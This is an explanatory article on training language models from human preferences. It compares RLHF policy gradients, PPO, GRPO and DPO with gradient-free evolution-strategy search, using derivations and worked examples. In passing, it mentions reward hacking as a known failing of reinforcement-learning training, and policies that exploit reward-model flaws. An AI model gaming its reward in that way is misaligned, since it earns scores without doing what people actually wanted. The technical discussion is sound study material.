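# Black-box search in place of gradients for training language models on human preferences

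## Training on human preferences and the case for dropping the gradient

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in text from the internet. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will read them, often by having people pick the better of two answers to the same question. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which describe how a tiny change to each number inside the network would change its score, but nobody can calculate a gradient through a person's judgement. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second network to predict what people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. A rival proposal, black-box search over the model's parameters (parameter search for short), does not use gradients. It makes small random changes to the numbers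 inside the model, scores what each altered model writes, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well.

### Language models as policies

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, therefore treated the model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt x, the action is an entire response y, and the policy is the probability distribution π(y | x) from which the model samples.

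The policy depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training changes. The parameter count d was 774 million in the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained and 175 billion in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Standard RLHF is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A response has no effect on the next prompt, whereas a robot's action changes what the robot sees next. Each complete response also gets a single reward, a number for how good it is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out these differences and gives an example of what the further training achieves. A model trained only to predict web text was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name and then rambled about internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that had gone through RLHF and related training answered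 in two sentences and stopped.

### Gradients and backpropagation

Training a network by gradients requires a loss, a number that falls as the network does better. For next-word prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats with fresh text.

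Backpropagation computes all d slopes exactly, using two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the text through the network layer by layer and computes the loss. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to turn the slopes at one layer into the slopes at the layer before. One backward pass is enough however many parameters there are, whereas measuring the slopes one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each of several billion parameters.

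The case for search starts from two requirements of gradient-based training, one of which is memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the computer must store them, along with the gradients and, with the popular optimiser Adam, a running history of past gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training took up to twelve times as much memory as running the model. On one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, they could run a 30-billion-parameter model but could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with Adam.

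The other requirement is that every link between the parameters and the loss has a slope. Training on human judgement involves three links: the parameters fix the probabilities of responses, the model samples a response at random from those probabilities, and a person reads the response and gives a verdict. Only the first link is smooth, because sampling produces one particular string of words or another, and a verdict either changes or stays the same. The reward, which is the person's verdict, therefore has no gradient that a computer could calculate. The policy does have one, because the probability of any given response varies smoothly with the parameters, and the policy-gradient algorithms that are standard in RLHF use it.

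### From comparisons to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues reported two findings that favour asking people for comparisons rather than absolute scores. In early experiments, people found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and in synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had reached a similar view with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), from which modern RLHF descends. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds.

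Comparisons are still noisy. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Any method that learns from such data, by gradients or by search, has to average over much disagreement.

The standard way to turn noisy choices into a number is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward r and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

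P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these chances unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. They also found it helpful to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes err even when one option is far better.

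A reward model is a network that learns these rewards. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. For each recorded comparison, with y⁺ the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one that the person rejected, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the score is one point below. This loss is smooth in the reward model's parameters, so backpropagation trains the model without difficulty. The person's verdict is a fixed label, so no gradient has to flow through the person.

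The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that disagreement between people is noise around one true reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work out what the fitted reward means when people want different things. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda count from voting theory. A response that nearly everyone finds acceptable can then outrank one that more people would prefer in a direct comparison. Training on "human preference" therefore already involves a choice about whose preferences count for how much.

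A reward model is useful in practice because it reduces how much human judgement training needs. Christiano and colleagues called using people directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive", because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues' work on language used between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons for the main models, while training the policy took two million sampled responses.

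### Expected reward minus a penalty for drift

Given a reward model, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses earn a high reward on average. Taken alone, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and its scores mean little for text of a very different kind. Ziegler and colleagues noted that maximising their reward with no constraint would lead the policy to produce incoherent text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀:

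maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E means the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and it is zero when the two distributions agree. In practice Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times this logarithm from the reward of each response. A response that the new policy produces twice as often as the old one thus loses about 0.69β. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. (Conventions differ: Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their β works the other way round.)

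Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned these pieces into the recipe that made RLHF famous. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 in three steps:

1. They trained the model to imitate demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. They fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.
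3. They trained the policy against that reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, using the policy-gradient algorithm PPO.

The contractors preferred the output of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

RLHF worked, but Lambert writes that it takes far more computing, data and time than training on demonstrations alone, and that it is harder to control because the reward model at best approximates what people want. Lambert also considers RLHF essential for a strong model, although it is now one of several training stages that follow next-word prediction.

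### The argument for search

The claim that search could replace this machinery for language models goes back to the 2023 work of Malladi and colleagues, whose main concern was memory. They introduced MeZO, a zeroth-order optimiser, which uses only a function's values and never its computed gradient. MeZO needs no backward pass, so training takes about as much memory as running the model. *FZOO* (2025), another zeroth-order method, credits MeZO as the first use of the classical zeroth-order algorithm to fine-tune large language models.

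Human preferences were a second motive for dropping the gradient. Malladi and colleagues wrote in their introduction that backpropagation cannot optimise non-differentiable criteria, such as human preference scores and safety standards, and that adapting a model to such criteria typically involves expensive RLHF. An optimiser that needs only function values does not have this restriction. After a first test on other non-differentiable scores, they named preferences as a promising application, and in their conclusion they called non-differentiable objectives "a particularly exciting area". They did not train on human preferences, so their 2023 work provides no evidence of how well search would do at it.

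Later papers repeat or extend this argument. Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, cite Malladi and colleagues for the view that zeroth-order methods are "inherently fit" for objectives such as human preferences, but warn that they converge slowly in large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make a broader case for training without backpropagation. They use evolution strategies, which search for better parameters by averaging many random perturbations, each weighted by its score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) likewise presents it as an advantage of evolution strategies that they do not need a differentiable objective. The title of *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) indicates that work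 on the idea continues.

The proposal comes in two versions. In the milder one, a reward model still scores the responses, and search replaces only the backpropagation through the policy. This saves memory, but developers must still collect comparisons and fit the reward model. In the more radical version, people compare the responses of perturbed policies directly, without a reward model. Zhang and Ying (2024) take this second approach in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. They describe human feedback as "a natural source of zeroth-order information" and argue that a reward model can overfit, rest on a wrong account of how people choose, and fail on responses unlike those it learned from. Each evaluation takes one run of a network in the first version and a few seconds or minutes of a person's attention in the second.

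Spelled out, the argument for search has five premises.

1. Backpropagation cannot pass through a preference objective. This is true if the human verdict, taken as a function of θ, has no derivative for the chain rule to work with.

2. Training by gradients therefore needs an expensive detour. For that to follow, every gradient-based method would have to build something extra, such as a reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, at a cost that search avoids.

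3. Search needs only evaluations of outputs. Scores or comparisons of what the perturbed models write would have to carry enough information to show which way to move θ.

4. Enough evaluations are affordable. The number of evaluations that a useful improvement takes, multiplied by the price of each, must fit a realistic budget even when d runs into the billions.

5. The resulting model is at least as good. People would have to like its responses no less than those of a model trained by gradients at similar cost, and it must not have earned its score by exploiting flaws in the reward or by losing other abilities.

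## How current methods train on a reward they cannot differentiate

Ziegler and colleagues used backpropagation to train a language model on human preferences in 2019. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues wrote that backpropagation cannot optimise human preference scores. This claim is compatible with the earlier work because "non-differentiable" can describe the human judge, the sampling of words or the reward model, and only some of these are non-differentiable.

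### The judge, the sampling step and the reward model

A human judge is a black box. Nobody has a formula linking the words of a response to the verdict, so the verdict cannot be differentiated. Some automatic rewards also give no usable gradient. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a method for training several language models together, gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so the reward has no useful slope anywhere.

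Sampling tokens is a separate obstacle. At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These steps are smooth, but the computer then draws one token. A tiny change in θ might move the probability of "good" from 0.50 to 0.51, but the token drawn is still either "good" or some other word. The chain rule therefore cannot be applied through the draw, even if the reward that follows is smooth. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), sampling is the only step that is not differentiable when a transformer, the standard kind of language model, generates text.

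The learned reward model is differentiable because it is a neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score varies smoothly with those numbers. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses this property to move the representation of a whole response towards a higher reward before converting it back into tokens. Most methods do not use this property. *Grad2Reward* (2026) points out that earlier work using language models as judges took only the final verdict and treated the rest of the judge as a black box.

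Premise 1 of the argument for search is thus correct about a person's verdict, but the main RLHF algorithms do not need the derivative of that verdict to train a model.

### The policy gradient

The way round the problem is to differentiate the average reward instead of the reward of any one response. For a prompt x, the average is a sum over all possible responses:

E[r] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y).

The parameters θ appear only in the probabilities π. The reward of a given response is a constant, since a person's opinion of a particular text does not change when the model's weights do. The gradient of the average is therefore

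∇E[r] = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced by π ∇log π:

∇E[r] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) goes through the same steps for a language model, but the result is much older. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) list three names for it: the score-function estimator, the likelihood-ratio estimator and REINFORCE. They also explain that it requires the probabilities to vary continuously with the parameters, but allows the reward to be discontinuous and the samples to be discrete.

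The derivation never differentiates the reward r. The reward is only a number that multiplies a gradient, so it can come from a network, a test program or a person. *REAL* (2026), which trains language models as judges, states the assumption this requires, that the reward does not itself depend on the policy's parameters. A reward given by a person who sees only the text meets this assumption.

Current methods still compute the policy's gradient by backpropagation. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same quantity used in next-word prediction. Each update samples a response, obtains its reward, and then treats the response as if it were training text, weighted by that reward. In Schulman and colleagues' terms, this is ordinary backpropagation on a surrogate loss in which the sampled reward is a constant. The backward pass runs through the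 policy but not through the judge or the sampling step.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and can give only two answers. It gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and answer B otherwise. A person likes A, which earns a reward of 1, and dislikes B, which earns 0. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has probability one half.

The average reward is the probability of A. Its slope is P(A) × P(B), or 0.25 at θ = 0, which the policy gradient should recover. Raising θ slightly from 0 increases log P(A) at a rate of 0.5 and reduces log P(B) at the same rate.

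| Answer sampled | Reward r | ∇log π | r ∇log π | (r − 0.5) ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A single sample gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0 with equal chance. These average 0.25, which is the true gradient. The person has only said which answer is good, without giving a slope. Search could also solve this problem by nudging θ up and down and comparing the scores, but the example does not require it.

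### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

The standard way to reduce noise in the estimates is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the reward. In the last column of the table, the baseline is 0.5 and both samples give exactly 0.25, so the noise disappears.

Baselines matter more when rewards have an arbitrary zero point, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 10 to both rewards, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10, changes neither the person's preference nor the true gradient. But a sample of A now gives an estimate of 5.5, and a sample of B gives −5. These still average 0.25, but it would take a great many samples to estimate that average accurately. Subtracting the average reward of 10.5 fixes this, and each sample again gives exactly 0.25.

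Subtracting a constant from the reward does not bias the result, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. It does so because probabilities add up to one, so raising some must lower others. The usual KL penalty contains θ, but the extra term this creates averages to zero for the same reason, so the derivation still holds. Real policies have far more than two possible responses, and no baseline removes all their noise, but Schulman and colleagues write that using the average reward as the baseline generally reduces it substantially.

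The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO and GRPO, which Qiu and colleagues describe as the predominant algorithms in this kind of training, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from the text so far. The baseline can therefore change from token to token as a response goes well or badly. PPO also limits how much the policy learns from one batch of samples. For each token it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the computer sampled it, and it maximises

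min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token has become 1.2 times as likely as before, so the token contributes no further gradient. With a negative advantage, the same happens once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. This allows several updates from the same samples without the policy running far away from them. The price is complexity: Lambert counts four models in a PPO run, namely the policy, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and the value model.

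GRPO does without the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own baseline:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses score 2, 2, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the score. If all four responses get the same score, the prompt affects the update only through the KL penalty.

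With these refinements, practical algorithms no longer follow the exact gradient. *GradAlign* (2026), which uses GRPO's gradients to choose training problems, proves that the gradient estimate is unbiased for rewards of 0 or 1 if the samples are fresh and the normalisation, clipping and KL penalty are left out. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of a prompt's average gradient but not its direction. Engineers accept these departures from the exact gradient to make training steadier, and none of them depends on whether the reward has a derivative.

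### The noise that remains

Policy gradients lose information by using only the reward's value. A reward of 0.7 for a 500-word answer does not show which words earned it or how to improve them. If the reward's slope were available, an estimator could use that too, and Schulman and colleagues note that such estimators tend to have lower variance where both kinds of estimator apply.

The variance of a policy gradient estimate can grow with the length of the response. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares policy gradients with evolution strategies on this point. A policy gradient relies on random actions, and ∇log π is a sum with one term for each action. When individual actions have little correlation with the final reward, the variance grows almost linearly with the number of actions. Evolution strategies instead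 draw random parameters once per trial, so the corresponding term does not depend on length. This is an argument for using search on language models, whose responses may run to thousands of tokens. However, the noise in search tends to grow with the number of parameters.

It is unclear how much the noise hurts in RLHF. Salimans and colleagues worked on simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on sensible text. Nel (2026) reports in *GRADE* that Ahmadian and colleagues found in 2024 that simple variants of REINFORCE could match or beat PPO in RLHF, which they attributed to the strong starting point.

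### DPO and stored comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the sampling and the separate reward model. Zhang and Ying set out the relationship on which it depends. The standard objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, has an exact solution if the policy can be any probability distribution whatever:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

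The best policy takes the original model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

This means that one can read the reward off the policy, by checking how much more likely each response has become. Z(x) would be impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the expression into the usual loss for a reward model leaves a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

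−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ).

As before, y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. At the start of training, the policy equals the original model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

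Every part of this loss is smooth in θ. The two responses are stored text, so training does not involve sampling tokens, and the verdict only determines which response goes in which place. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore train the model on human preferences much as it trains a classifier. DPO has no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop, so it is hard to reconcile with premise 2, which says that gradient-based training needs a compute-intensive workaround.

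DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. Its exact solution is for a policy that can be any distribution, which a network with a fixed design can only approximate. Zhang and Ying add that the theory covers only single-step problems or ones in which each action has a predictable result. This includes ordinary text generation, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, but excludes tasks in which the environment responds unpredictably partway through.

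Standard DPO also learns only from responses that someone has already collected and compared. It has no comparisons for new kinds of response that the policy begins to produce, although online versions gather fresh ones during training. According to Nel, methods of this family also need preference data in a suitable form and cannot directly optimise an arbitrary score, such as the output of a classifier or a set of rules. Policy gradients can still be used for such scores.

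### Back-propagating through the reward model

The reward model is differentiable, so the sampling of each token is the only step that stops its gradient from reaching the policy. Several researchers have tried to replace that step with a differentiable approximation.

The usual tool is the Gumbel-softmax. One way to draw a token with the right probabilities is to add a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit and take the token with the highest total. All the randomness then comes from outside the network, and the only step without a slope is the choice of the highest. The Gumbel-softmax replaces this choice with a weighted mixture:

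weight of token i = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ) / τ),

where ℓ is the logit, g the random number and τ a temperature. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993 and 0.007. The reward model then receives a blend of the two embeddings, and its gradient can flow back through the weights into the policy. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* uses the same device to design DNA and proteins.

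The resulting gradient has low noise but is biased, because it is computed for a model that outputs mixtures of tokens. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the noise. A common compromise, the straight-through estimator, uses the real token in the forward pass and computes the gradient in the backward pass as if the mixture had been used.

Nel tested both versions on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the score of a sentiment classifier. On held-out prompts, the straight-through version reached an average reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. Its gradients had a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. The version that fed mixtures forward was unstable and reached 0.590.

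These figures show that the approach can work, but not that it beats reinforcement learning in general. The continuations had at most 64 tokens, training lasted 250 steps, and all the methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The straight-through policy also drifted much further from the original model, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. Some of its advantage may simply come from moving further under the same penalty.

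*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient more cautiously. It keeps GRPO and its sampled responses, and uses the gradient only to decide which tokens should get more of the update. For each token, one backward pass through the reward model estimates whether making that token more likely would raise the reward. A token gets a larger weight if GRPO's planned change to it looks helpful, and a smaller one otherwise. The weights average one, so good responses are still reinforced overall and bad ones suppressed. In one bad response, which named a search engine from inadequate clues, the method gave the word "Google" extra suppression.

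The method did better than plain GRPO on average in all four settings. With the base version of Qwen3-14B, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 37% to 50%. With the version already tuned to follow instructions, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates rose from 10% to 13% and from 22% to 27%. The extra computing took only 6% to 9% of GPU time. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response in the Qwen base setting, the win rate dropped to 33%, below plain GRPO, so the gain depended on the reward model's gradient picking out the right tokens.

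Both methods need access to the reward model's internals, and both need the reward model to split text into the same tokens as the policy. Neither can use a person's judgment directly. They extract more information from a learned reward model, and they inherit its errors.

### What is left of the argument for search

Policy gradients need only the reward's value, and DPO needs only a record of which response won, so a non-differentiable reward is not by itself a reason to use search. Malladi and colleagues' remark is true of backpropagating directly through the verdict, but not of the way RLHF uses backpropagation.

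Premise 2 is also wrong about the purpose of the reward model. Developers train one to save human labour, not to obtain a gradient, since a person's score could go straight into the policy-gradient formula. Search would also need that labour if people had to judge every perturbed model. In practice, search may also keep the reward model. Galatolo and colleagues, for example, use search to optimise the objective of a REINFORCE variant with a learned reward model.

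The remaining arguments for search concern computing resources and reliability. Policy gradients and DPO both need a memory-intensive backward pass through the policy, and PPO also needs a value model. Long responses can make policy gradients noisy. Qiu and colleagues argue for search largely on such grounds. They say that reinforcement learning handles long-delayed rewards inefficiently, depends heavily on the choice of base model, encourages reward hacking and gives inconsistent results from one run to the next. All four criticisms would still apply if the reward were smooth.

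In a narrower case, the missing gradient is the policy's. The formula E[r ∇log π] requires a policy that assigns differentiable probabilities to its outputs. It does not directly apply when the goal is to improve a model that always picks its most likely token, for example, because the model's output is no longer a random draw. Search can still score what such a model writes.

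## How random search over a model's parameters works

Parameter search treats the whole process from a model's parameters to its score as a single function, R(θ). A model with parameters θ answers some prompts, and R(θ) is the average reward of its responses. The search doesn't need the gradient of any step in this process.

### One update, step by step

Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies (ES) to language models in about the simplest form possible. Each update goes as follows:

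1. The computer draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, where N is the population size. Each list has d entries, one per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It multiplies each list by a small number σ and adds the result to the parameters. This gives N slightly different models, with parameters θ + σεₙ.
3. Each of these models writes responses to a batch of prompts.
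4. The reward function scores the responses, which gives each model a total Rₙ.
5. The computer subtracts the population's mean score from each Rₙ and divides by the population's standard deviation. The result is a z-score, zₙ.
6. It multiplies each list of noise by its model's z-score, averages the N lists, and moves θ by a small multiple α of that average: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ zₙεₙ.

(This σ is a fixed number, the width of the noise. It has nothing to do with the logistic function σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry model.)

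Here is one update for a model with two parameters and a population of four:

| Perturbed model | Noise on θ₁ | Noise on θ₂ | Reward | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1 | −1 |

The weighted noise for θ₁ adds up to 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 1.0, or 0.25 after dividing by four. The average for θ₂ is −0.15, so the update raises θ₁ and lowers θ₂. Model 4 scored badly with a higher θ₁, so its −0.9 lowers the average for θ₁. It is impossible to tell from a single row which parameter caused a good or bad score, and only averaging over many rows can separate their effects.

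The z-score works like the group advantage in GRPO, except that GRPO compares several responses from one model, while ES compares several models. Dividing by the standard deviation also adapts the step length, as *FZOO* shows for a closely related method. Where the score barely depends on the parameters, the perturbed models all score about the same, so the standard deviation is small and the step gets longer; where the score changes sharply with the parameters, the step gets shorter.

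### The two-point estimator

ES tries many directions at once. A search can also try just one direction ε and go both ways along it. This is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), and its estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = [R(θ + σε) − R(θ − σε)] / (2σ) × ε.

The fraction is the slope of the score along ε, a single number. Multiplying it by ε gives a vector of d numbers that an optimiser can use in place of a gradient. Any one draw gives a poor estimate of the gradient, because the vector always points along or directly against ε, whose direction is random.

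The estimate is right on average, though. When σ is small, the fraction is approximately Σⱼ εⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the true slope with respect to parameter j. Entry i of the estimate is therefore approximately Σⱼ εᵢεⱼgⱼ. The entries of ε are independent, so εᵢεⱼ averages one when i and j are the same parameter and zero otherwise, and the sum averages gᵢ. Individual estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of parameters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), who study ways of making ES more efficient, call it sample-inefficient compared with gradient-based training.

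### Evolution strategies as a policy gradient over parameters

The usual ES estimator uses a one-sided score for each perturbation:

∇E[R(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[R(θ + σε) ε].

Salimans and colleagues derive the evolution strategies (ES) estimator from the formula behind REINFORCE. In that formula, the policy gradient is the average of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled response. ES samples a whole set of parameters, θ̃ = θ + σε, instead of a response. The log-probability density of drawing θ̃ is −‖θ̃ − θ‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to θ is (θ̃ − θ) / σ², which equals ε/σ. Multiplying this gradient by the reward and averaging over samples gives the ES estimator.

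Evolution strategies (ES) is a policy gradient method that randomly perturbs the model's parameters instead of sampling tokens, which lets it avoid backpropagation. The usual policy gradient requires ∇log π, and computing that for a language model takes a backward pass through the whole network. ES instead uses the gradient of the log-density of the perturbed parameters. When the noise is normal, this gradient is just the noise already drawn, scaled by a constant.

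Baselines can be used here too. Subtracting the unperturbed score R(θ) from every reward leaves the estimator's average unchanged and, as Salimans and colleagues point out, turns the estimator into a finite difference in a random direction. If each ε is paired with its mirror image −ε, the estimator is SPSA averaged over several directions.

As the left-hand side of the formula shows, ES optimizes the average score of all the models in a cloud around θ, not R(θ) itself. Salimans and colleagues describe this average as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the original objective.

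### The two-answer example by search

The policy from the previous section gives answer A, with reward 1, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise gives answer B, with reward 0. Its average reward therefore equals the probability of A, and the true slope of the average reward at θ = 0 is 0.25. Suppose the search tries steps of ±0.1 from θ = 0. The average reward is 0.52498 at θ = 0.1 and 0.47502 at θ = −0.1. The search divides the difference by 0.2, the distance between the two points, and gets a slope of 0.2498, very close to the true value, without computing a derivative.

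This calculation uses the exact average reward at each point, which in practice the search has to estimate from answers. If each of the two models gives a single answer, both earn the same reward about half the time, and the estimated slope is 0. Otherwise the estimate is +5 (a 28% chance) or −5 (23%). These estimates average 0.25, but their standard deviation is about 3.5, compared with 0.25 for a policy gradient from one answer with no baseline. With larger steps of ±1, the standard deviation falls to about 0.31, but the average estimate also falls, to 0.23, because the curve bends over that distance. Choosing the step size σ always involves this tradeoff between reducing noise and measuring the slope at the starting point accurately.

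Another remedy is to replace sampling with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The same parameters then always produce the same response to a prompt. Qiu and colleagues used greedy decoding so that any difference in score between two perturbed models would come from their parameters.

### A reward with a step in it

If the model in the example uses greedy decoding instead, it answers A whenever θ is above zero and B whenever θ is below, so the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0. The slope of the reward is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so neither backpropagation nor an ordinary policy gradient can optimize it.

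Noise in the parameters turns the step into a ramp. A perturbed model has parameter θ + σε and answers A if this is positive, which happens with probability Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average reward over the cloud is therefore a smooth curve, even though every model in the cloud earns exactly 0 or 1. The following figures are for σ = 0.1:

| θ | Average reward, Φ(θ/σ) | Slope of the average | Chance that at least one of 30 perturbed models answers A |
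|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.99 | almost 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.159 | 2.42 | 99% |
| −0.2 | 0.023 | 0.54 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 0.0013 | 0.044 | 4% |
| −0.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.000015 | 0.0009% |

The signal is strong near the step. Five noise widths away, the curve still has a nonzero slope, but a population of 30 will almost never contain a model that answers A, so all 30 almost always get the same reward and the update is zero. Salimans and colleagues make the same point about search in general, which can learn only if some of the perturbed models do better than others. In some Atari games, their perturbed networks tended to take one fixed action whatever was on the screen, and search worked only after the researchers changed how the network normalised its inputs.

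Wider noise lets the search detect changes in reward farther from the current parameters. With σ = 0.5, the slope at θ = −0.5 is 0.48, which is large enough to guide the search. But in a language model, the noise changes every parameter at once, and too much of it severely degrades the model. When Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004 in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the mean reward fell by 70% to 100%.

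Noise can also be too small. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient at θ. That gradient is useful when the objective is smooth, but it is zero between the steps of a stepped objective, so the noise has to be wide enough to cross some of them. A real language model has less of this problem than the example here, because its score averages over many prompts and each response involves many token choices. Some of those choices will be close calls that a small perturbation can flip.

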